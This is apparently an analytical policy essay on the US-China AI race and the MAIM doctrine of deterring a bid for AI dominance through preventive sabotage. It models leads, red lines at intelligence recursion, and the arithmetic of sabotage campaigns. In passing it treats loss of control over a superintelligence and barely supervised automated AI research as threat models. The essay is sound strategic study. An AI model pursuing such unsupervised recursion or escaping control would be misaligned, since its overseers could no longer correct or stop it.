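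Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The difference between this result and Anthropic's twofold speed-up may be smaller than it looks, because the two companies may measure progress differently.

If the difference between the two companies is real, it affects how long the American lead will last. Whichever American company is ahead sets the national frontier, so a speed-up at one company is enough to move it. China's lag would then depend on how quickly that company's methods spread. Anthropic tried to slow that spread by removing details from METR's report.

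### Using the lead to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He wants companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up, which differs from the conclusion the company's May paper might suggest. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but he wants the United States to keep its lead during the slowdown.

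A lead therefore gives the leader time to slow down or stop. If the leader stopped and the follower continued at its previous pace, an eight-month lead would last eight months, which is less than Amodei wants. But the follower might slow down too. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese laboratories can do with their own chips, researchers and data from what they get from the United States. The latter includes smuggled chips, the results of espionage and the outputs of American models. If American models stopped improving, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy.

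If the follower's pace fell to a fraction f of its earlier value, a lead of L months would last L/f months. An eight-month lead would last a year if the follower slowed to two-thirds of its earlier pace, and two years if it slowed to one-third. Nobody can calculate f from a list of release dates, so the size of the lead alone does not determine how long the United States could pause without losing it.

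### From models to forces

A lead in models also doesn't reliably show which country uses more AI. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, thinks the American strategy of relying on frontier models may be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. Anthropic accepts part of the argument. In its unfavourable scenario for 2028, Chinese models are slightly weaker than American ones, but China gains the advantage by adopting them faster in its economy, armed forces and security services.

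The delay between having a model and using it can be put into the calculation. Suppose the leader takes u months to put a new capability into service and the follower takes v months. The lead in fielded capability is

L + v − u.

If the United States is eight months ahead in models but needs 18 months to put them into service, while China needs six, China fields the capability four months earlier. These delays are invented, but imaginable given how slowly armed forces buy. Anthropic expects much shorter delays, writing that a state could within weeks field a new capability for targeting or finding software flaws. That seems plausible for a cyber unit that already has the computers and staff. A drone swarm also needs drones, trained crews and factories to replace losses, none of which a better model supplies. China leads the United States in robots, according to Caixin Global, so it could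 be behind in models and still have more machines for them to control.

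## Threatened sabotage and the line it would enforce

A government that is behind in AI can try to catch up or try to stop the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, March 2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on stopping the leader, called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, no state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

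Hendrycks and colleagues predict that powerful states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and they advise governments to organise these threats in ways less likely to start a war.

### The premises

MAIM starts from the premise that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival can control it. A rival that keeps control may be able to design weapons that overcome every defence, perhaps even a nuclear deterrent, and if it loses control, the AI itself endangers everyone. Promises don't remove this threat. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

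Whether a controlled superintelligence could overcome nuclear weapons is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat attempts to find submarines or intercept missiles, even if a superintelligence directed those attempts. If Fearon is right, a state with secure nuclear forces has less to fear from a rival that keeps control of its AI, though those forces would not protect it from an AI that nobody controlled.

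The size of the gap between rivals matters too. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that any country will dominate while the United States and China remain only months apart. A commenter on their essay accepts that the danger comes from the gap rather than the absolute level of a rival's AI, but adds that if progress accelerates, a gap of a few months can become a large gap in capability. A steady eight-month lead is likewise worth more when capability doubles faster.

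MAIM also rests on the premise that AI projects are easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier development needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, the supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a project needs to stay competitive. Some critics think sabotage would only delay a determined state.

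Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from these premises that no state can expect to finish a bid for dominance, because its rivals will disable the project first. This conclusion also requires the leader to back down instead of fighting back. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* makes that assumption explicit and estimates the probability of each step, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. These estimates are one researcher's judgement, but they show that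 the forecast can be unlikely even when each step is more likely than not.

Chinese leaders would first have to see the danger in these terms. In February 2026, RAND strategist Michael Mazarr wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports found Chinese experts did not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) notes that by September, China's state security minister had written that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. That is a reason to worry about cyberattacks, but it falls well short of the fear of subjugation that MAIM depends on.

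### The ladder and its safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder that rises from covert sabotage to overt cyberattacks, then physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally broader hostilities that threaten assets unconnected with AI. A state that starts low gives its rival a chance to stop and learns whether a milder attack is enough. The first three rungs deter by denial, because attacks on the AI project make the rival's bid likely to fail, while the top rung deters by punishment.

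Several measures are meant to limit how far a crisis escalates. States would build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. They would discuss in advance which projects they considered threatening. Inspections, some of them AI-assisted, would reduce their reliance on spies. States would also avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

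*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains why a government might be asked to leave its most valuable technology exposed. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which would make the situation dangerously unstable. The superpowers accepted a similar kind of exposure in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences. AI companies would have a harder task, because their security would have to keep out criminals and terrorists while remaining weak enough for a foreign intelligence service to get through.

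### Enough to stop the other side

MAIM changes what a state needs enough of. The saturation test asked for a level a* of a state's own AI that keeps it safe against every level b that the rival can reach. Sabotage works on b instead. If a state can keep its rival's AI at or below some level B, it only needs

V(a, b) to be acceptable for every b ≤ B,

and a modest a may be sufficient for that. A state then has enough when it can reliably stop the other side's AI at B, even if its own is much weaker. Russia is the clearest example. It has little chance of building superintelligence first, as TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the article that introduced MAIM to the public, acknowledges. But if Russia could disrupt the American and Chinese projects, it might still be secure. Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to attempt sabotage, because it cannot otherwise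 compete.

Two rivals can both have the ability to disrupt each other's AI projects, whereas only one can have a lead. The American ability to disrupt a Chinese project does not reduce the Chinese ability to disrupt an American one. The tradeoff is that each side gives up the hope of finishing first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that mutual deterrence slows a state's own AI progress as well as its rival's, and doubt that it could halt progress permanently.

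B is the weak point, because a state that relies on sabotage must know what it is trying to prevent before it can judge whether it has the means to prevent it. A state that counts chips can at least say how many it has, even if it cannot say how many are enough. B also sets a limit that nuclear deterrence did not need, since it caps what a rival may build at the point where others will attack.

### Prevention instead of retaliation

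The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. The two arrangements differ in important ways:

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What states try to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
| When the deterring state acts | After the attack | Before the bid succeeds |
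| What has to be secure | The weapons for retaliation | The means of sabotage |
| What has to stay exposed | Each side's society | Each side's AI projects |
| What happens if deterrence fails | Both societies suffer devastation | The bidder loses time or its project, unless the conflict escalates |

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much the threat of retaliation contributes to nuclear deterrence. Suppose a state is considering a first strike that would disarm its enemy with probability π. Success is worth V, the attempt costs I, and failure brings retaliation that does damage D. The state gains by attacking only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is positive, so the prize has to be larger than

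V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 10 percent, the prize must be worth more than 910 to justify an attack. If failure brought no retaliation, D would be zero and the prize would only have to be worth more than 10.

The same formula can describe a bid for dominance in AI, with π as the chance of finishing before sabotage stops the project. On the lower rungs of the ladder, D is small, because a state whose project fails is roughly where it would have been if it had never tried. Mazarr's RAND colleagues objected in an earlier essay, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so a state that wants superintelligence may as well try. David Abecassis of MIRI adds in *Refining MAIM* that MAIM's own supporters describe the prize as total and permanent dominance. He argues that with V that large, the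 threat of delay is too weak, and states would have to threaten broader punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. The threat would make the state spend resources on protection and might push it towards less risky methods. If the state still went ahead, its rivals would have clear evidence of its intentions. These effects make the threat more useful, but they would slow the race without ending it.

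The deeper objection is that MAIM gives states a reason to strike first. In Mazarr's words, "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD." The Cold War was relatively stable because neither side could disarm the other by attacking first. A state that suspected an attack could wait, since it could still retaliate if the suspicion proved correct. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may lose its only chance to act, because a rival that reaches superintelligence might be able to block any sabotage. Each side therefore has a reason to act on incomplete evidence. Mazarr and two colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

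Hendrycks and Khoja had replied to similar comparisons with MAD in September 2025, before Mazarr made this charge. Wildeford and Delaney had listed seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including clear attribution of an attack and forces that survive it, and found most of them missing or doubtful in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation". They argued that states would disrupt a project because they saw it as an imminent threat, much as the United States had acted against Iran's nuclear programme. In their view, states would not need a retaliatory force, and the danger of sabotage could deter a state even if it might never learn who was responsible.

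This fairly describes how MAIM was always meant to work, since the paper's abstract already defined it as "preventive sabotage". But some of the confusion came from its supporters' own wording. The TIME article calls for the United States to make clear that threatening AI projects "will provoke retaliation", and the paper's conclusion uses the phrase "retaliatory response".

The reply answers the objection that MAIM lacks a second-strike capability, but not Mazarr's objection, since he agrees that MAIM relies on prevention and considers that the problem. The comparison with Iran doesn't help much either, because Iran had no nuclear weapons when the United States attacked its programme, whereas China and the United States could each respond to an attack on their data centres with nuclear weapons.

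Hendrycks and Khoja offer a better defence, arguing that the pressure to strike early comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. If frightened governments are going to consider sabotage anyway, an agreed escalation ladder gives them steps to take before missile strikes. The strength of this argument depends on what governments would do without the doctrine. Mazarr saw no sign in early 2026 that either Washington or Beijing was thinking about preventive attacks, and announcing a readiness to carry them out could create a fear that did not exist before. He wants both governments to promise not to attack each other's AI and to invest in resilience, which Frelinger and Mueller also favour in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026).

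### Recursion as the line

Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing the line at intelligence recursion, or AI research done without people. Hendrycks and Khoja consider it the most plausible route to sudden dominance. They also consider it a plausible way to lose control, because people would supervise very little of the work. With the line there, companies and governments could still use AI for everything else, including to assist human researchers.

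Abecassis tests this line against conditions from deterrence research. A rival must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, the threatening state must be able to see the crossing, and both sides must understand where the line is. He thinks recursion does badly on all three conditions.

His first objection is that it comes too late. Once AI systems can design their successors, acceptable work, such as writing software, may lead very quickly to a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. In the proposal's own example, recursion speeds up progress tenfold. If a rival took three months to notice it, confirm it and decide what to do, the leader would by then have made as much progress as it previously would have in two and a half years.

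Progress towards recursion is also gradual. AI takes over more of the research each year, and at no point does it obviously become a different activity. A state could move forward in steps so small that none of them justified an attack, a tactic that strategists call salami slicing. A simple calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose AI does a share x of the research almost instantly, while people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then speeds up by a factor of

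1 / (1 − x).

When AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast. At 90 percent it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 percent, 100 times. In practice, a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably limit the gain well before that. But a laboratory could get most of the benefit of recursion while its researchers still approved each new design, and it could truthfully say that its research was not fully autonomous.

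Anthropic's speed-up in 2026 is consistent with this. People still took part in the research, and informed observers disagreed about whether the company had crossed its own threshold. A rival government would have had even less information with which to judge.

A line defined by speed would close the loophole, but it would bring back the difficulty of measuring a speed-up. Abecassis also considers forbidding models that would make recursion possible. But a model trained to program well will probably be good at AI research too, so this limit would also forbid projects that nobody intended as a bid for dominance. It would also share the usual weaknesses of capability limits, since developers cannot reliably predict what a model will do or rule out later improvements to it.

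AI researchers see a similar trade-off. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants disagreed about whether to set red lines for autonomous research, and even supporters expected them to be hard to apply. One said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. Another, a former researcher at a leading laboratory, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed rule applies regardless of circumstances, which makes it crude but also prevents people from arguing for exceptions.

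### Lines further back

Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Present methods of training a frontier model require both. Other states can see a chip factory or a large data centre long before anyone uses it to build superintelligence, so they would have years to respond. Abecassis accepts that this line would also delay some of the benefits of AI, because the aim would be to prevent advanced AI development altogether rather than police its final stage.

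An earlier line is easier to watch but harder to enforce. Every major AI power already has large data centres, so a state that announced this line today would have to exempt them or demand that its rivals dismantle them. Its threat would also be less believable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments see training AI as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. A government that might risk war to stop an imminent superintelligence is much less likely to do so over a factory that also makes chips for hospitals and banks.

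Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as governments understand better what superintelligence could do, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. That may be right, but governments changed their minds about nuclear weapons after two bombs had destroyed two cities. If an attack on a chip factory becomes acceptable only after an equally clear demonstration, that might be too late for the early line to serve its purpose.

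### Months, years and ambiguity

Hendrycks and Khoja read Abecassis as fearing a recursion that lasts days or weeks. They reply that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which they believe would give rivals plenty of time. If the projections are right, this answers the objection that a recursion would be over before anyone could respond. But nobody has observed a full recursion, and rivals would have to act before the leader's AI could protect the project, which may happen well before superintelligence.

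A slow recursion also makes salami slicing easier. If the change takes two years, a rival has time to act but may never see a clear crossing, whereas a change that takes a week would leave little doubt that something had happened but perhaps no time to act. Mazarr expects an even slower and more uneven process, with superintelligence emerging through many small steps and at different times in different fields. On that view, there would be no single moment when one country could seize dominance, and so no obvious moment for a rival to attack.

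Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the problem of salami slicing by arguing that a line does not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. They have not said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also influence behaviour despite using vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that drawing the line at "AGI" would be too vague, but think that governments could start with a rough line and clarify it in talks. If talks failed, mild sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far.

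Ambiguity does have an advantage against small steps, because no step is certain to be safe. Suppose a state advances in 20 steps, each with a 5 percent chance of provoking sabotage. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95^20,

or about 64 percent. A precise line would have let the state take every step up to the line without any risk. The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same, however. After ten steps without a response, the state may conclude that its rival is more tolerant than it seemed and start to take larger ones.

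Delaney offers an example of ambiguous deterrence that supports both sides. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, and Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that NATO wouldn't respond. So the ambiguity restrains Russia, but mostly from bold moves, because a state that wanted to find out where the line was would try small incursions.

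The power-grid example is weaker than it looks because everyone would notice a blackout, and the only uncertainty is how severe it must be to bring a nuclear response. With recursion, governments could disagree about whether anything had happened at all. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals will probably disagree about how much it has strengthened each of them. Courts can settle what "reasonable" means in a particular case, but no court could settle for Washington and Beijing whether a research project had become a recursion. Attacking a power grid is also unusual, whereas automating more research is ordinary business for an AI company.

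Anonymous sabotage is also a poor way to show a rival where a line is. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early sabotage can do this, and also that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. But the owner of a project that keeps failing may blame its engineers or suspect the wrong country, and will not know which step provoked the attack. A state that wants its rival to understand has to reveal itself and accept a greater risk of escalation.

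Hendrycks and Khoja concede that recursion may be too close to superintelligence to serve as the line. In that case, they write, inspections and other transparency measures could help states commit to earlier lines with more room for error. This brings them closer to Abecassis, but he had already pointed out that the original proposal was circular. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, yet a state cannot credibly threaten to enforce a line if it needs the inspections to know whether anyone has crossed it. Spying might provide that information at first, although AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. Otherwise, Abecassis suggests, a state would have to threaten things it can already see, including assets with no clear connection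 to dangerous AI. Its rival would have good reason to call that blackmail and refuse.

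## How much capacity for sabotage would be enough

A red line in AI development deters nobody unless some state can enforce it. Under MAIM, states would enforce it through sabotage, so a government that relied on MAIM would want to know how much sabotage is enough, much as McNamara's planners wanted to know how many megatons were enough. Critics and supporters have mostly debated this without numbers, but the answer depends mostly on four quantities: how often a state can attack, how likely an attack is to succeed, how much delay a successful attack causes, and what share of the rival's computing power it reaches.

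### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose a state attacks every T months. Each attack succeeds with probability p, and a success reaches a share c of the computing power behind the rival's project. If an attack that reached all of it would cost d months, the project loses on average p × c × d months out of every T. Its speed falls to

s = 1 − (p × c × d) / T

of what it would otherwise be.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker targets the leading AI project every four months. Half the attacks succeed, and each success delays the whole project by three months. The project loses an average of 1.5 months out of every four, so it runs at 62.5 percent of its normal speed. The attacker's own AI is nine months behind, and nobody attacks it. It gains 0.375 months on the leader every month, so it needs 24 months to catch up. If the leader has 12 months of work left at full speed, it finishes in about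 19 months, so the attacker does not have enough capacity for sabotage.

It comes close, though. When the leader finishes, the attacker is less than two months behind, so a government that could live with a two-month lag would already have enough. In general, if the attacker is G months behind and the leader has W months of work left, the attacker catches up after G / (1 − s) months and the leader finishes after W / s. The attacker catches up in time only if sabotage takes away at least

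G / (G + W)

of the project's time. In the example that is 9/21, or 43 percent, and the campaign takes away 37.5 percent. A success rate of just over 57 percent would make up the difference, and so would an attack every three and a half months. No intelligence service is likely to know its chances that precisely.

The table keeps the other figures of the example and changes only the lead.

| Leader's lead | Share of its time the project must lose | Success rate the attacker needs |
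|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 27% |
| 6 months | 33% | 44% |
| 9 months | 43% | 57% |
| 12 months | 50% | 67% |
| 24 months | 67% | 89% |

Waiting raises the success rate a rival needs, much as a longer lead does. If the leader has only six months of work left instead of 12, a rival nine months behind needs a success rate of 80 percent.

Averages also leave out luck, which matters when there are only a few attempts. The attacker would finish its own project in month 21, so it needs three successes to delay the leader that long. If it attacks at the end of months 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17, it has five attempts and an even chance of at least three successes. If it starts two months later, a leader that has been delayed only twice finishes before the fifth attempt. The attacker then needs three successes in four attempts, and its chance drops to 31 percent. A government that worked through these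 figures would see a strong reason to attack before it was sure it had to.

### What attacks have achieved so far

David Abecassis of MIRI doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state from reaching its goal, and expects it only to cause delay. Developers watch a model's performance closely during initial training, so they may well notice tampering before training ends. They can then return to a copy saved before the damage, losing the work done since that copy was made.

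Software can also destroy hardware. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. According to Abecassis, it probably reached only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. An AI project may be harder to hit, because its chips can be of different makes and belong to several companies, whose staff can cut the power once they notice something wrong. With the same reach, the campaign in the example would delay a 12-month project by about two weeks.

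The evidence on physical attacks is more recent. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The strikes cut off power and triggered fire-suppression systems, whose water caused further damage. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and that a nearby strike damaged the third, in Bahrain. Iran struck again within weeks, and the last reported strike, in early April, put several zones completely out of action, according to Tom's Hardware. At the end of April, Amazon still expected repairs in the Emirates to take several months, and its status page listed 37 services there as disrupted (Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged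 UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026)).

Iran therefore attacked more often than the saboteur in the example and did damage that took at least as long to repair. But it hit only a tiny share of Amazon's computing power. Both sites stayed partly in operation, and Amazon urged its customers to move their work to other regions. An AI project is delayed only until it can resume work somewhere, which may take much less time than rebuilding the damaged site.

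Moving an AI project after an attack requires spare computing capacity elsewhere. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that demand for AI computing exceeds supply, and estimates that the United States needs at least $500 billion of computing beyond current projections by 2030 to close the gaps. A private company that lost its main data centre might have to wait for capacity or outbid others for it, whereas a government that considered the project vital could take capacity from another user. The same attack would therefore delay a national project less than a commercial one.

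A state could also target the supply of new equipment. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. Existing chips would keep running, but most of the world's AI computing power is less than a year old, so losing new supply would soon hurt a leader. China has some ability to restrict supply without an attack, because American data centres depend on certain Chinese-made components. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* also treats this dependence as a lasting opening for tampering.

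The remaining evidence comes from games. In two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and one based on the scenario *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he calls his sample limited. Players' guesses about what an attack would do are also weak evidence about real data centres.

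The arithmetic may help explain why mutual sabotage could go on for a long time. If each side slows the other to 62.5 percent of full speed, the follower stays nine months of work behind and the leader still finishes first, after about 19 months instead of 12. If the leader is better at sabotage, the follower loses ground. For example, if the leader keeps 80 percent of its speed and the follower keeps 50 percent, the gap grows from nine months of work to 13.5 by the time the leader finishes.

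### From denial to punishment

A state with too little capacity to stop a rival's project can still hope to deter it, because deterrence depends on whether the rival thinks the bid is worth making. In the formula for a disarming strike, pure denial sets the damage D to zero, so a bid for dominance is worth making whenever its chance of success π is greater than I/V, the cost of the attempt divided by the value of dominance. A government that valued dominance at 100 times the cost of the project would go ahead unless its chance of success was below 1 percent. The campaign in the example leaves the leader at least an even chance of finishing first. To deter such a government at even odds, the attacker would have to threaten damage worth 98 times the cost of the project, nearly as much as the value of dominance.

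Damage on that scale requires attacking things other than AI, so Abecassis expects a threat of mere delay to shift towards punishment. He thinks denial is the more stable kind of deterrence when a state can all but guarantee that the forbidden act will fail. He allows, in MAIM's favour, that governments often dislike risk, and that a leader who expects to lose an enormous investment may hold back even when the expected gain is positive. But fear of a rival can also make leaders take risks they would normally refuse.

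Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a threat is useful even if it only slows the rival, sends a signal and forces spending on protection. In the example, if the leader diverts a tenth of its effort to protection, its speed falls from 62.5 to about 56 percent. It now finishes after 21.3 months, while the attacker catches up after 20.6, so the threat has made an insufficient campaign sufficient. But the protection presumably has some effect. If it lowers the attacker's success rate by even two points, from 50 to 48 percent, the leader is narrowly ahead again.

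Theft would help the attacker more reliably. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM suggests that stealing a rival's model is itself a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two. If a theft cut the attacker's lag from nine months to six, the original campaign would be enough, since the attacker would catch up after 16 months. Stolen models still need chips to run on, so a country with far fewer chips than the leader could have the leader's best model and still be able to do less with it.

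The delay a government needs also depends on how it plans to use the time. Six months might be plenty for opening negotiations or repairing the worst flaws in a power grid, but nearly useless against a rival two years ahead.

### Whether anyone would carry it out

Capacity that a government dares not use adds little to deterrence. Delaney lists the possible means in order of severity:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres;
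- sabotage that is hard to trace, such as hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage grid connections;
- frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers;
- missile strikes with conventional warheads;
- nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure;
- nuclear explosions high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of the country.

A nuclear strike could set AI development back by years, and air defences would probably not stop every warhead. It is also the least likely form of sabotage, because the target would be another nuclear power. Planners who counted nuclear strikes would find China's capacity ample, but they might find it far too small if they counted only cyberattacks.

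The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued in 2025 that the threat of sabotage is not credible. As Mazarr restates their case, neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither could trust its intelligence about the other's progress enough to justify starting a war.

The figure of hundreds of targets may overstate the task. Brookings notes that disabling cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline, and the biggest training runs still depend on a small number of very large sites. An attacker that only wanted delay could concentrate on those sites. But it would still be attacking the territory of a nuclear power, and the threat of escalation also discourages sabotage. Washington has left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Wildeford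 and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to such a response. The United States could strengthen this effect by committing in advance to massive retaliation, which they call risky but not obviously riskier than a MAIM arrangement without clear lines.

Delaney's forecast puts numbers on these doubts. The last column multiplies the estimates as they accumulate.

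| Premise | What has to happen | Probability if the earlier premises hold | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| China fears an American monopoly on superintelligence | It expects the Communist Party to fall or China to stop being a great power | 70% | 70% |
| China attacks | Its attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| The United States gives way | It backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | 25% |

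Delaney describes the final 25 percent as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. But the second premise already includes a six-month delay, so on these figures the chance of the delay is 42 percent, and 25 percent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives way. The result is sensitive to small changes in the premises' probabilities. It would be 51 percent if each were 80 percent, and 12.5 percent if each were 50 percent.

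Each figure combines several judgements. The first has to allow for Chinese experts who doubt that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence, and who might not see the danger coming. China might decide not to attack because it fears escalation or expects to catch up quickly by copying or stealing American models. Delaney thinks an attack would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. On the third premise, the US might give way because the American public dislikes war and because China might slow its own AI in return. But Washington might ignore the threat, since China has issued many "final warnings" with little follow-through, or it might carry on in protected data centres.

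The 60 percent for the second premise covers both whether China would attack and whether the attacks would work, so it cannot be used as an estimate of p in the formula. The six-month threshold is more useful. The campaign in the example delays the project by 1.5 months in every four, so it would take 16 months to cause a six-month delay. By then the 12-month project would be only about three months from completion.

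### Better AI on both sides of the attack

Cyberattacks are the easiest kind of sabotage to use, and their success rate increasingly depends on AI. The clearest evidence comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Its developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month through 2025. In April 2026 they fixed 423, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found 271 of the bugs fixed in a single release, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity. Two of the bugs that AI models found were 15 and 20 years old.

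An attacker with the same model could have found the same bugs. One bug is seldom enough, because a real attack usually has to combine flaws in more than one of Firefox's layers of protection. But Anthropic points out that Mythos Preview can combine flaws by itself. The model alarmed a Chinese security analyst, who wrote that China was "still sharpening" its swords while its rival had mounted an automatic Gatling gun.

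Whether the attacker or the defender gains more depends largely on the speed of repair. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), assuming defenders can write repairs and get them to users quickly. Mozilla could do both, but more than 100 people had to contribute code, and its engineers say there are more bugs to find. The owners of a data centre can also update their own software quickly, but they have less control over the power grid that supplies it, which is repaired slowly.

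If Mozilla's optimism proves right, governments have the most to lose. Mozilla had long thought it unrealistic to eliminate such flaws, so it aimed to make attacks so expensive that only somebody with a practically unlimited budget could afford them. A state preparing to sabotage a rival's AI has that kind of budget and could pay for the few flaws that remained, but its money would be no help if the flaws were all eliminated.

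Sabotage capacity therefore cannot be a metric independent of the AI lead. The leader can search its own systems with a better model than the attacker has, and repair the flaws it finds before the attacker's model catches up. The best American models could exploit about half of the Chrome flaws, while Kimi K3 failed on them, which shows how much weaker a follower's model can be at this work. As the lead grows, the follower's success rate probably falls, and the table of leads above shows that the rate it needs rises. If a growing lead cut the follower's rate from 50 percent to 30 percent, the follower would have enough sabotage capacity against a leader three months ahead but not against one six months ahead.

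Two things weaken this dependence. First, some defences work against whole classes of attack, so they may hold even against a stronger model. Mozilla redesigned one part of Firefox after outside researchers repeatedly escaped through it, and its logs show that AI models later tried the same route many times and failed. Second, physical sabotage needs little AI. Iran damaged Amazon's data centres with drones, although no Iranian company is near the frontier of AI. A follower that fell too far behind to break into the leader's computers could still cut their cables or bomb them, so a growing lead pushes it towards more dangerous methods.

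### What dispersal and hardening take away

Sabotage would be enough whatever the lead if p × c × d is at least as large as T, because the project would then, on average, lose time as fast as it gained it and never finish. With an attack every four months that succeeds half the time, each success would have to delay the project by eight months. In this respect sabotage passes the saturation test, provided that, as with nuclear forces, the other side cannot push the key terms towards zero. Submarines met that condition for nuclear weapons because an attacker could not find them. The target of sabotage can reduce both p and c, and it can also reduce d if it moves its work quickly.

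Dispersal lowers c. If the leader in the example spreads its project over four equal sites and each successful attack disables one, its speed rises from 62.5 percent to about 91 percent. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but the leader would still gain from dispersal as long as the split reduced its speed by less than 31 percent. Mazarr recommends dispersal, along with hiding parts of the AI system, active defences and spare capacity, because he wants no one to be able to launch a disabling first strike. These measures would reduce a rival's capacity for sabotage, which MAIM's supporters would see as removing the restraint on a bid for dominance.

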